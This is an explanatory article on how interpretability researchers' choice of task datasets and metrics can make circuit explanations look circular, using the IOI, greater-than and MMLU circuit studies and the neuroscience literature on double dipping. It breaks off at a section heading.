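# Circular reasoning in interpretability datasets built around an expected algorithm

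## How a circuit study gets its dataset, and where the reasoning can become circular

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network uses to turn its input into its output. Much of this work concerns language models, and most of it studies one task at a time. Researchers pick a task that the model can do, write prompts that require it, and search for the part of the network that performs it. The prompts and their expected answers form the task dataset. Researchers often have a procedure in mind before they begin, called the expected algorithm, and they may write or select prompts that suit it. If so, the data can favour their explanation before they run any experiments.

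### Models, circuits and faithfulness

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, or one or more digits. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

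A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. They test the proposal with ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something that lacks the information it carried and seeing how this affects the model's answer. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output over the dataset, or its output on a different prompt. The last method is also called activation patching, and the different prompt is called the corrupted or counterfactual prompt.

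Researchers usually measure the model's answer with the logit difference, which is the score for the correct answer minus the score for a chosen wrong answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), the field's most familiar task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

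Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's score survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, which is the model with all its components ablated. Suppose the average logit difference is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit, and 2.5 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. It is 0 when the circuit has the same logit difference as the empty circuit, and 1 when it has the same logit difference as the full model. Because the formula compares only logit differences, two very different computations can have the same faithfulness.

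The formula also depends on choices made before the search begins. Mueller and colleagues observe that the metric and the counterfactual prompt largely define the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random name, the task being measured is choosing the right name over a random one, which is narrower than producing the right name unaided.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

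Researchers carried out the early circuit studies by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow those studies shared. Researchers notice a behaviour, create a dataset that reproduces it, and choose a metric. They decide how finely to divide the network, for example into whole attention heads or individual neurons. Then they run many patching experiments and discard every component and connection whose removal hardly changes the metric. What remains is the circuit, and they then form and test hypotheses about what each part of it does.

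One example in that account is a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small completes the year with a number above 17. The metric is the total probability of endings above 17 minus that of the rest, and the corrupted sentences create no bias against particular endings. The researchers traced the comparison to feed-forward blocks in late layers, and found earlier attention heads that identify the starting year. The study is careful, but "greater than" is already built into its metric. A model that favoured a year shortly after the first one would also score well, because the metric treats 18 and 99 alike.

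Researchers have good practical reasons for working this way. Explaining everything a language model does on its training data was not feasible. Conmy and colleagues explain that researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour "to isolate only the algorithm for one particular task", since a vague behaviour would produce a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. But this approach assumes that the task has only one algorithm and that a well-chosen dataset will isolate it. Researchers also repeat the steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components", so their opinion of the explanation they got from one dataset influences their choice of the next.

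Conmy and colleagues automated only the search for the circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the whole network and works backwards from the output. It removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the search works but weaker evidence that the circuit is right, because people had already chosen the task and metric, and ACDC was judged by whether it agreed with the circuits those people had found. Conmy and colleagues also report that the search methods they compared were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

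Once researchers have found a circuit and named its algorithm, they usually score the circuit on more prompts. These tend to come from the same generator, a program that fills the slots of fixed sentences from lists of names, places or objects. The MIB benchmark is stricter than most. It has 40,000 IOI prompts, divided into sets for discovery, tuning and testing, and its private test set uses names and objects absent from the public training and test data. A circuit that relied on particular names would do badly on the private set, but one that relied on sentence form would do so only if the test sentences had a different form.

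### Checks a dataset must pass

By 2026, researchers had also automated part of the choice of data. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released CircuitKIT, a library that grades a public dataset before the user runs circuit discovery. Its eight core checks include whether each answer is a single token, whether the model already answers correctly often enough, whether the logit difference is large enough to work with, and whether the ordinary and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens. The library then rates the dataset green, yellow or red. Yellow means the results may be noisy, and red means the data is unsuitable for discovery.

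The paired prompts must be the same length because several search methods subtract the model's activations (its internal values) on one prompt from those on the other, position by position. Rai and colleagues give the standard argument for checking accuracy, which is that high performance suggests a mechanism is present, while low performance suggests the mechanism is poorly defined or missing.

The rules change what a study is about, though. By default, CircuitKIT drops prompt pairs of unequal length. In a demonstration on 334 rows of harmful and harmless requests, this filter removed 69, about a fifth, so the resulting circuit describes the model's refusals only on requests that matched in length. The checks that Seth and colleagues list concern whether the data suit the discovery method. None of them tests whether another algorithm would give the same answers on every prompt, so a dataset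 can pass these checks and still be useless for telling two explanations apart.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described a related error in brain research, which they called double dipping: "the use of the same data set for selection and selective analysis". Brain scans measure activity in tens of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers commonly pick out the interesting ones before analysing them in detail. If they use the same measurements for both steps, they will select some voxels because random noise made them look interesting, and that noise will then appear as a finding.

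They demonstrated this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scanning runs, they selected the voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They split the runs only after this selection, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. It did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the kind of judgement in the real scans. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still significantly above chance.

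So the same procedure had produced one false result and exaggerated another. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish completely circular analyses, in which the assumptions alone determine the result, from the more common kind, in which assumptions distort a result that still partly reflects the data. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. Using data twice is not always wrong, and their rule exempts cases where the selection cannot bias the final statistic. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes the same point against looser versions of the rule.

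The usual fix is to use independent data, selecting with one half and testing with the other. In a circuit study, this solves only one problem. If researchers adjust a circuit until it scores well on a set of prompts and then report the score on those prompts, they are double dipping in the original sense, and fresh prompts will show that the score was inflated. But if the generator produces only prompts that suit the expected algorithm, fresh prompts from it will suit the algorithm too. The scores may be accurate and repeatable but still cover only the cases on which the explanation was bound to look good. Kriegeskorte and colleagues mention a bias of this sort, the selective reporting of accurate results, but set it aside to focus on statistical distortion.

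Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, comes closer to the present case. His definition of circular analysis covers any analysis that tests a model in a way that almost invariably accepts it, and then accepts the model because of that test. Noise can cause this, but he focuses on tests that compare the model with a weak alternative. In a worked example, he builds an artificial brain network and tests whether its "controllable core" is significant. The core scores 3.02, which is significant (p < 0.01) when compared with random networks that lack the known modules of the cortex and score about 2.72. It is not significant (p = 0.36) when compared with random networks that include those modules and score about 3.00, so the apparent discovery was a by-product of modules that were already known.

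Circuit studies also use weak baselines. The zero point of the faithfulness scale is a model with everything ablated. CircuitKIT adds a comparison with random sets of components of equal size. In tests on six models and two tasks, every circuit beat the random sets, by factors of 1.2 to 7.2 where the ratio could be computed. This shows that the circuits are better than nothing and better than chance, but a claim about an algorithm needs a comparison with a rival algorithm. Rubinov's benchmark consists of established knowledge, whereas nobody may yet have thought of the relevant rival for a language model, which makes the problem harder to notice.

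### When answers cannot separate two algorithms

A little probability theory makes the problem exact. Let A be the expected algorithm and B a rival. The evidence for A over B is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observations if the model uses A divided by their probability if it uses B. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of A over B after the data = likelihood ratio × odds of A over B before the data

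In a toy case, A doubles a number, B squares it, and the dataset contains only the inputs 0 and 2. Both algorithms answer 0 and 4, and so does the model. Since both hypotheses predict these answers with certainty, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought doubling was four times as likely as squaring before seeing the answers should still think so afterwards. Repeating the two prompts ten thousand times doesn't help, because each answer multiplies the odds by 1. A single prompt with the input 3 would distinguish the two algorithms, because doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9.

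In the IOI sentence above, "name the person mentioned only once" and "name the person who is not doing the giving" both lead to "Mary". If the two rules agree on every prompt in a dataset, researchers can't tell from the model's accuracy on that dataset which rule it follows. Their reasoning becomes circular when they cite that accuracy as support for one of the rules. More generally, a study is circular to the extent that its data would have supported the expected algorithm whether or not the model used it.

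The reasoning is seldom completely circular, mainly because circuit researchers also look inside the model. The likelihood ratio for all the evidence is the ratio for the answers times the ratio for the internal measurements given those answers, and the second ratio can be far from 1 even when the first is 1. For example, a model that follows the mentioned-once rule has to detect that "John" occurs twice, while a model that looks for the giver does not. If ablating the heads that detect repetition ruins the model's performance, that favours the mentioned-once rule, even though the answers alone did not.

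How much the internal evidence helps depends on the dataset again. One popular search method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of a connection as

(sender's activation on the ordinary prompt − sender's activation on the corrupted prompt) · (slope of the metric at the receiver)

If a component behaves identically on both prompts, the first bracket is zero and so is the score, even if the answer depends heavily on that component. For example, if the corrupted prompts change the names but keep the grammar, components that only track grammar will score zero, though a giver-based rule might need them. Researchers who design the contrast around A can therefore unintentionally remove the traces of B from the circuit.

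Internal results can be ambiguous in other ways. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who altered a model's activations along what seemed to be the correct direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. Activating a second direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. Anyone who tried only the first would have taken the result as confirmation. An internal measurement counts in favour of A only if B predicts a different result, so someone has to work out B's prediction as well.

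### Three claims of increasing strength

Reports on circuits often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The preservation claim is that the circuit preserves the model's scores on the prompts in the dataset. The solution claim is that the model uses algorithm A to solve those prompts. The generality claim is that the model uses A wherever the task comes up.

A faithfulness score directly supports the preservation claim, at least for the kind of ablation used, but it gives the solution claim much less support. In CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the attention heads involved are well known from earlier work. CD-T found a circuit that scored 0.89 when they patched everything outside it and 1.00 when they set everything outside it to zero. Yet none of its 15 top-ranked components was a known IOI head, and 12 were feed-forward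 blocks. EAP-GP, the method with the largest overlap with the known heads, recovered two thirds of them, and its circuit scored 1.00 on the patching test but only 0.22 on the zeroing test. The overlap figures cover only the top 15 components, and the scored circuits were larger, so CD-T's circuit may contain known heads further down its ranking. Even so, someone who had only the faithfulness scores would probably have picked CD-T and come away with a very different idea of how the model does the task.

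Lin and Liu argue that "validation is not identification." They examined ten well-known interpretability papers and judged that five used a validation score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires. Three more did so in part, and none of the ten had a section devoted to such assumptions. They chose the sample by hand and one person did the coding, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the practice is. A follow-up used two coders and 30 papers but relied on titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to list assumptions. Their argument does not really depend on the counts, because a high score is compatible with more than one mechanism, and anyone who claims a particular mechanism should give some reason for excluding the others.

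Moving from the solution claim to the generality claim requires different prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) asks whether a circuit captures a concept or merely fits accidental cues in the dataset that defines it, and notes that the discovered circuit can change when the dataset does. Conversely, a model may use several mechanisms on one dataset. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), existing workflows can combine these mechanisms into a single circuit, and the resulting solution claim may be true of none of the prompts.

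The common choices in building a dataset thus put different claims at risk:

| Choice | Effect on the evidence | Claims most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a circuit and scoring it on the same prompts | Chance agreement inflates the score | Preservation |
| Writing prompts on which the expected algorithm works | Rival algorithms may give identical answers | Solution, generality |
| Corrupting only what the expected algorithm uses | Components that a rival needs may score zero | Solution |
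| Keeping only prompts the model answers correctly | Errors that might count against the algorithm disappear | Solution, generality |
| Allowing only single-token names and numbers | The model never has to assemble a name or number from parts | Generality |
| Treating all prompts as one group | Separate mechanisms may merge into one circuit | Solution |

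## Writing prompts on which the expected algorithm works

Circuit researchers tend to choose tasks that a short procedure can solve, because the procedure gives them something definite to look for inside the model. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI study, made this a condition in *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, a public appeal for new tasks. The ideal task occurred in the model's training text and had a "simple heuristic" that GPT-2 Small implemented. Redwood described the IOI heuristic as filling in the name that has appeared only once so far. A model counted as implementing a heuristic if its answers correlated with the heuristic's.

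These are sensible criteria for finding a tractable problem. But they require the model's behavior to match the heuristic, so that match can't later count as evidence that the model uses the heuristic. IOI is a good case to examine because researchers have tried to distinguish between its rival rules using both new prompts and experiments inside the model.

### Fifteen templates and two versions of the rule

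In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". They generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each template also had a version with the first two names swapped. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. All of these words were single tokens.

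The list allows 9,900 ordered pairs of names, which makes a large sample look varied even though the sentence structure hardly varies. Every template introduces two people, mentions one of them again as the subject of the last clause, and stops where the other person's name should come. The subject gives something, or means to, in 13 templates and speaks in the other two. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

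Wang and colleagues state the algorithm in two ways. In their introduction, it is to predict the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Later they give three steps, shown here for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The introduction's rule requires some grasp of grammar, while the three steps require only matching words. The rule and the steps give the same answer on every sentence the 15 templates can produce, and later accounts still conflate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the three steps and explains that the repeated names are removed "because they are the subjects performing the action". That is true of the templates but not of English in general, where people often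 mention the recipient of a gift twice. Mueller and colleagues kept the task in their benchmark because researchers had studied it so extensively.

### The 26-head circuit

Wang and colleagues had evidence beyond the model's answers. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends along chosen connections while holding its other effects fixed. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", so that the grammar stayed the same but no name was repeated.

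The researchers identified 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which correspond roughly to the steps of the algorithm. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and signal that the name has already occurred. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) act at the end of the sentence, where they use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the name they attend to into the output, which is now usually "Mary". Of the other four classes, two produce the repetition signal by another route, one takes over when the Name Movers are ablated, and one makes the right answer less likely.

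To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences, and left the feed-forward blocks unchanged. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. This figure averages over all the templates, so it can hide differences between them, and it is of little use for studying the few sentences the model gets wrong. The test also did not settle which heads belong in the circuit, since a smaller version without the backup and opposing heads was about as faithful. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a gap between circuit and model, and found gaps of up to 3.09.

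The better evidence came from outside the templates. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens, the two main Duplicate Token Heads again attended strongly to earlier occurrences of the current token. The heads therefore very likely detect repetition, as the second step requires, but this result does not establish whether the model chooses its answer by removing repeated names.

### Prompts on which the rules disagree

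Testing that requires sentences where removing repeated names gives a different result from other plausible rules. Two simple alternatives are "output the least frequent name" and "output the name not mentioned last". The second roughly approximates the grammatical rule, because the last person mentioned in these sentences is also the subject of the last clause. In the table, DoubleIO and TripleIO are Nainani and colleagues' (2024) names for prompts in which the indirect object occurs two or three times.

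| Prompt | Remove duplicated names | Least frequent name | Name not mentioned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Subject repeated again: "Mary and John went to the store. John had a good day. John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| DoubleIO: "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to" | No name left | Tie | Mary |
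| TripleIO: "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to" | No name left | John | Mary |

Only the last two kinds of prompt separate the three rules. Wang and colleagues presented DoubleIO prompts as adversarial examples, reasoning that if the model relies on detecting duplicates, duplicating both names should cause errors. As they predicted, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit in 23.4% of these prompts, and the mean logit difference fell to 1.23. As a control, they used the same templates but made the extra sentence about the subject, as in the table's second row. The model gave the wrong name the higher logit in only 0.4% of the control prompts, and the mean logit difference was 3.64, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

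This was a successful prediction and good evidence that repetition affects the answer, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. The same result counts against the algorithm as they stated it. A model that removed every duplicated name would have none left on these prompts, and if it then guessed between the two people, it would be wrong about half the time. A model that chose the least frequent name would do no better, because both names appear equally often. GPT-2 Small was right on 76.6% of the prompts. Nainani and colleagues found that the model preferred the right name about 89% of the time on their DoubleIO prompts. Differences in the prompts may explain the gap between the two studies, but both rates are well above the 50% expected from guessing.

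The "not mentioned last" rule also doesn't explain either rate, since a model that followed it strictly would make no mistakes here. A model that applied the rule to about 53% of the prompts and guessed on the rest would be wrong 23.4% of the time. It seems more likely that the model adds up several signals that usually agree but conflict in DoubleIO. In that case, none of the three rules describes the model, and the original dataset could not show this because all the signals in it pointed to the same name.

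### Avoiding a name or avoiding a position

Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on two signals for avoiding the subject. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model can exclude the name "John" wherever it occurs, or it can exclude the second of the two opening names, whoever that is. In an ordinary IOI sentence, the two methods always exclude the same person.

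To separate them, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the position information was correct or inverted, and the name information was correct, unrelated or inverted. They ran the model on each kind, took the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, and patched it into the original sentences. They measured these logit differences, where a negative number means that the model preferred the wrong name:

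| Name information | Position correct | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six numbers fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × N

Here P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is inverted. N is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is inverted. Position has more than twice the weight of the name. If the heads carry the correct name but the wrong position, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99, or −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), and the model chooses the wrong person. If the position is correct but the name is inverted, the model still chooses the right person.

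*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the dominant part of the signal in the same way, as steering attention away from the first or second name in the opening clause. This is closer to "find where the repeated name first occurred and ignore that place" than to "remove all names that are duplicated". Wang and colleagues did not fully work out what the position signal is, but they think it mostly encodes the distance between the subject's two mentions, because lengthening the start of the sentence made almost no difference.

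Someone who started from the positions of the names could have written a quite different algorithm for the same dataset. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) evaluates one whose only intermediate step is to decide whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. It then answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. This algorithm is right on every standard IOI sentence without listing the names or removing any.

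The position experiment worked because Wang and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences in which the two signals conflicted. Their main contrast, between ordinary and three-name sentences, would not have worked because it removes the repeated name and its position together.

### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues then tested the original circuit on the new prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.895 on the base prompts, close to the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, but 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO. A score above 1 means that the circuit favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full model did. By this measure, the circuit appears to do well even on prompts where its supposed algorithm gives no answer.

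The explanation lies in how researchers test a circuit. Nainani and colleagues call it S2 Hacking, after S2, the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It works as follows on "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to":

1. The circuit is a list of heads at particular places in the sentence. It includes the heads that detect repetition only at S2, which here is the second "John".
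2. In the full model, the same heads run at every token. They can therefore detect the repetition at the second "Mary" as well, and the S-Inhibition Heads receive evidence against both names. Wang and colleagues had already seen these heads attend to both repeated names in their adversarial examples.
3. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. This includes the output of the repetition-detecting heads at the second "Mary", so the sign that "Mary" is a repeat disappears.
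4. The only repetition signal left is the one at the second "John". The S-Inhibition Heads now have a single name to suppress.
5. The Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, with less competition from "John" than in the full model.

The ablation thus does part of the task. On a base prompt, keeping the repetition signal only at S2 reveals little, because the subject is the only repeated name. A DoubleIO prompt repeats two names, so choosing where to keep the signal requires knowing which one is the subject. The researchers know this from the template, and their choice of position gives the circuit the answer. TripleIO adds another repetition of "Mary" that the full model has to process, but the ablation removes its signal from the circuit, and the gap between them grows.

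The scores of 1.285 and 2.586 are therefore poor evidence that the circuit explains the model. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's uncertainty on these prompts as well as its correct answers. Someone who reported only that the circuit chose the right name would have concluded that it generalised, even though it no longer behaved like the model.

The components themselves held up much better. Nainani and colleagues also searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. The new circuits reused every node of the original one and added some connections, with an overlap in connections of 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. This suggests that Wang and colleagues hadn't merely picked out heads that suit 15 templates, because a new search on prompts that break the algorithm should then have found different heads. So the narrow dataset was a reasonable guide to which components GPT-2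 Small uses, at least for sentences of this general type. It was a worse guide to the rule, because heads that match words, pass on positions and copy names could take part in several rules, including ones that handle DoubleIO quite well.

### Narrow tasks as model organisms

Wang and colleagues anticipate the complaint that IOI is narrow. They compare such a task to a model organism in biology, such as the fruit fly, which researchers study in detail because much of what they learn will hold for other species. They expect a rich description of one clearly defined task in one model to reveal phenomena that also occur elsewhere.

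This is a good defence of some of their findings. When they ablated all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also found heads that share the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. Both findings hold whichever rule the model follows, and later researchers learned from them what to look for in other circuits. The defence is weaker for the three-step algorithm. Research on fruit flies is useful to people who study other animals only if they check which findings apply to those animals, and a detailed description of one case can't show that.

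Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complicated behaviour than in the smaller model.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 Small more systematically with five models that had the same architecture and differed from one another only in random seed. All six got between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. For each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tried all 16,384 subsets, replacing the heads' activations with those from a different prompt to see whether the answer changed to match that prompt. The smallest subset that changed the answer had three heads in GPT-2 Small and two in each of the other models. Under a stricter threshold,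 the number also varied among the five models that differed only in seed, with some needing two heads and others three.

Models with almost the same training can reach near-perfect accuracy on IOI while using different numbers of heads, so that accuracy is weak evidence of how a model works internally. The different numbers do not prove that the algorithms differ, since one model may spread the same step over more heads than another.

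At a coarser level the models may have more in common. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an IOI experiment on six models, including three sizes of GPT-2 and much newer models such as Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. For each model the researchers extracted a "core", a small part of the space of internal activations, and intervening on it inverted the model's choice of name in every case. They extracted the cores from 165 natural sentence frames and tested them on other frames, new names and the 15 original templates. This guards much better against dependence on particular wording. However, it would separate the rival rules only if those rules gave different answers on some of the frames. Adding more frames that each mention the subject twice and the recipient once would not achieve that.

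### Greater-than beyond the year template

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied year completion in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* with an even narrower dataset than IOI's, but they did more to find out where their explanation stopped working. Every sentence followed the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with one of 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages, and a start year whose last two digits were between 02 and 98. On 10,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 Small gave later years 81.7 percentage points more probability than earlier or equal ones.

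A model that always answered 99 would satisfy "greater than" for every start year without comparing anything. To test for this, "How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" adds a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. A model that always answered 99 would score zero on this measure for every start year except 98, so its average would be about 1%. GPT-2 Small averaged 6.0%, with a visible cutoff at the start year.

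Their circuit has four feed-forward blocks and seven attention heads. It kept 89.5% of the model's probability difference when the rest of the model received sentences whose start year ended in 01. When they gave the 01 sentences to the circuit and the ordinary ones to the rest of the model, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured the wrong years. The circuit is therefore largely sufficient and clearly necessary on the template.

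Hanna and colleagues then looked for other tasks that would activate the circuit. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The <noun> started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a sentence about the price range of luxury goods. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, but this rose to 90.3% after they added one feed-forward block and two heads. The circuit is clearly not specific to the wording of one template.

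Searching for tasks that activate a circuit could become another form of circular selection if researchers stopped once they had found enough tasks that fit their expectations. Hanna and colleagues also reported the failures, which were more informative. For the prompt "The <noun> ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the correct completion is a number smaller than YY. The model produced a larger one, using the same circuit. The same thing happened with years BC, which count downwards. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have given a correct answer, the model repeated YY and relied on different components.

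So "GPT-2 Small computes greater-than" fairly summarises the model's behaviour on the template but is misleading outside it. The model runs a mechanism that favours larger numbers in certain contexts, but it does not reliably distinguish contexts where a larger number is correct from those where it isn't. The original sentences could not show this because a larger number was correct in all of them.

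The study does not rule out another explanation. There are only 97 possible two-digit endings for the start year, so the feed-forward blocks could hold a memorised table of the later years for each one. Such a table would give the same answers as a real comparison on every sentence in the dataset. Hanna and colleagues found that the model represents years in an orderly arrangement, as one might expect if it were comparing quantities. But when they removed the dimensions that carry this arrangement, performance hardly changed. They conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the circuit's more specific label.

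### Random labels in multiple-choice questions

A similar ambiguity arose in a study of a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested it on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. They studied how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, but not how it knows which answer is right.

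Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks, that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. Some of these heads, which they called Correct Letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy that label to the output. Each head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the end of the prompt with a key at each label. They compressed these queries and keys to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance, and guessed that the three dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list".

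This guess could hardly fail on ordinary MMLU questions, because the second option is always B. A head that selects the second item and a head that selects the letter B will attend to the same place in every prompt. Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the prompts. They replaced the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons, and removed the introductory sentence, but neither change made a significant difference. These tests give little evidence about whether a head uses position or letter, since B was still the label of the second option.

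Labelling the options with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, did separate the two explanations. The heads should have worked as well as before if the compressed queries and keys encoded only the order of the options, and failed if they encoded only the letters A to D. Instead, the heads recovered between a third and a half of the loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues infer that the compressed queries and keys encode some general information and some that is specific to A, B, C and D. They suggest that the model may have seen many lists labelled in the usual way during training and very few labelled X, P, B, G.

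Another experiment used the labels 1 to 4. Chinchilla did badly on these even without any intervention, and the Correct Letter heads did not seem to contribute. This limits where the circuit applies, but it is a weak test of the "Nth item" explanation because the model could barely do the task.

Lieberum and colleagues then wrote the heads' operation as a short program whose keys are a variable called "item_nums". They warn that the name is correct only to a first approximation, since it implies that the labels themselves make no difference. They think the discrepancy would matter a lot for predicting what the heads do with a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

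## Keeping only the prompts the model answers correctly

Chinchilla could barely answer questions with options labelled 1 to 4, so testing it on those labels revealed little about how it picks an option. Circuit researchers usually avoid this problem by discarding the prompts a model gets wrong before they search for a circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) describes this correctness filter as standard practice. The main argument for it is that nobody can explain how a model does something it doesn't do. If GPT-2 Small wrongly prefers "John" to "Mary" on an IOI prompt before any ablation, there is no correct choice for the ablation to destroy. Wrong answers can also cancel correct ones in the average. A logit difference of 3 on one prompt and −3 on another gives a mean of 0, and if the empty circuit also scores about 0, the faithfulness formula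 divides by a number close to 0.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested a search method that scores the same connection separately at different places in the sentence. For each model, they kept only the IOI prompts that the model answered correctly. On prompts that name the recipient first, GPT-2 Small was right 92.5% of the time and Llama-3-8B 71.7% of the time, so the filter removed about one in 13 of these prompts for GPT-2 Small and more than a quarter for Llama.

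Haklay and colleagues did the reverse for Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They wanted to find the components behind the bias, so they kept the prompts the model gave biased answers to and dropped the ones it answered correctly. In one prompt, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them". "She" is the doctor, but a model that associates nurses with women may choose the nurse. On such prompts, Llama-3-8B gave the right answer 34.5% of the time and the biased one 64.8%.

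A correctness filter would have worked badly here. When the nurse and the doctor swap places in the sentence, the stereotype and the meaning both lead to "nurse". Llama-3-8B was right on 81.6% of those prompts, but we can't tell from the answers alone how many it got right by stereotype. The biased errors, which the filter would have removed, are more informative because a model that followed only the meaning would not have made them.

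Filtering also removes some of the evidence about which algorithm the model uses. Every remaining answer is correct whichever algorithm produced it, so the likelihood ratio for those answers is 1. If Wang and colleagues had filtered their DoubleIO prompts, they would have discarded the errors that showed the effect of repetition. The number of discarded prompts is itself a result, and without it readers see only a perfect score that the filter produced.

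### How filtering changes the mix of mechanisms

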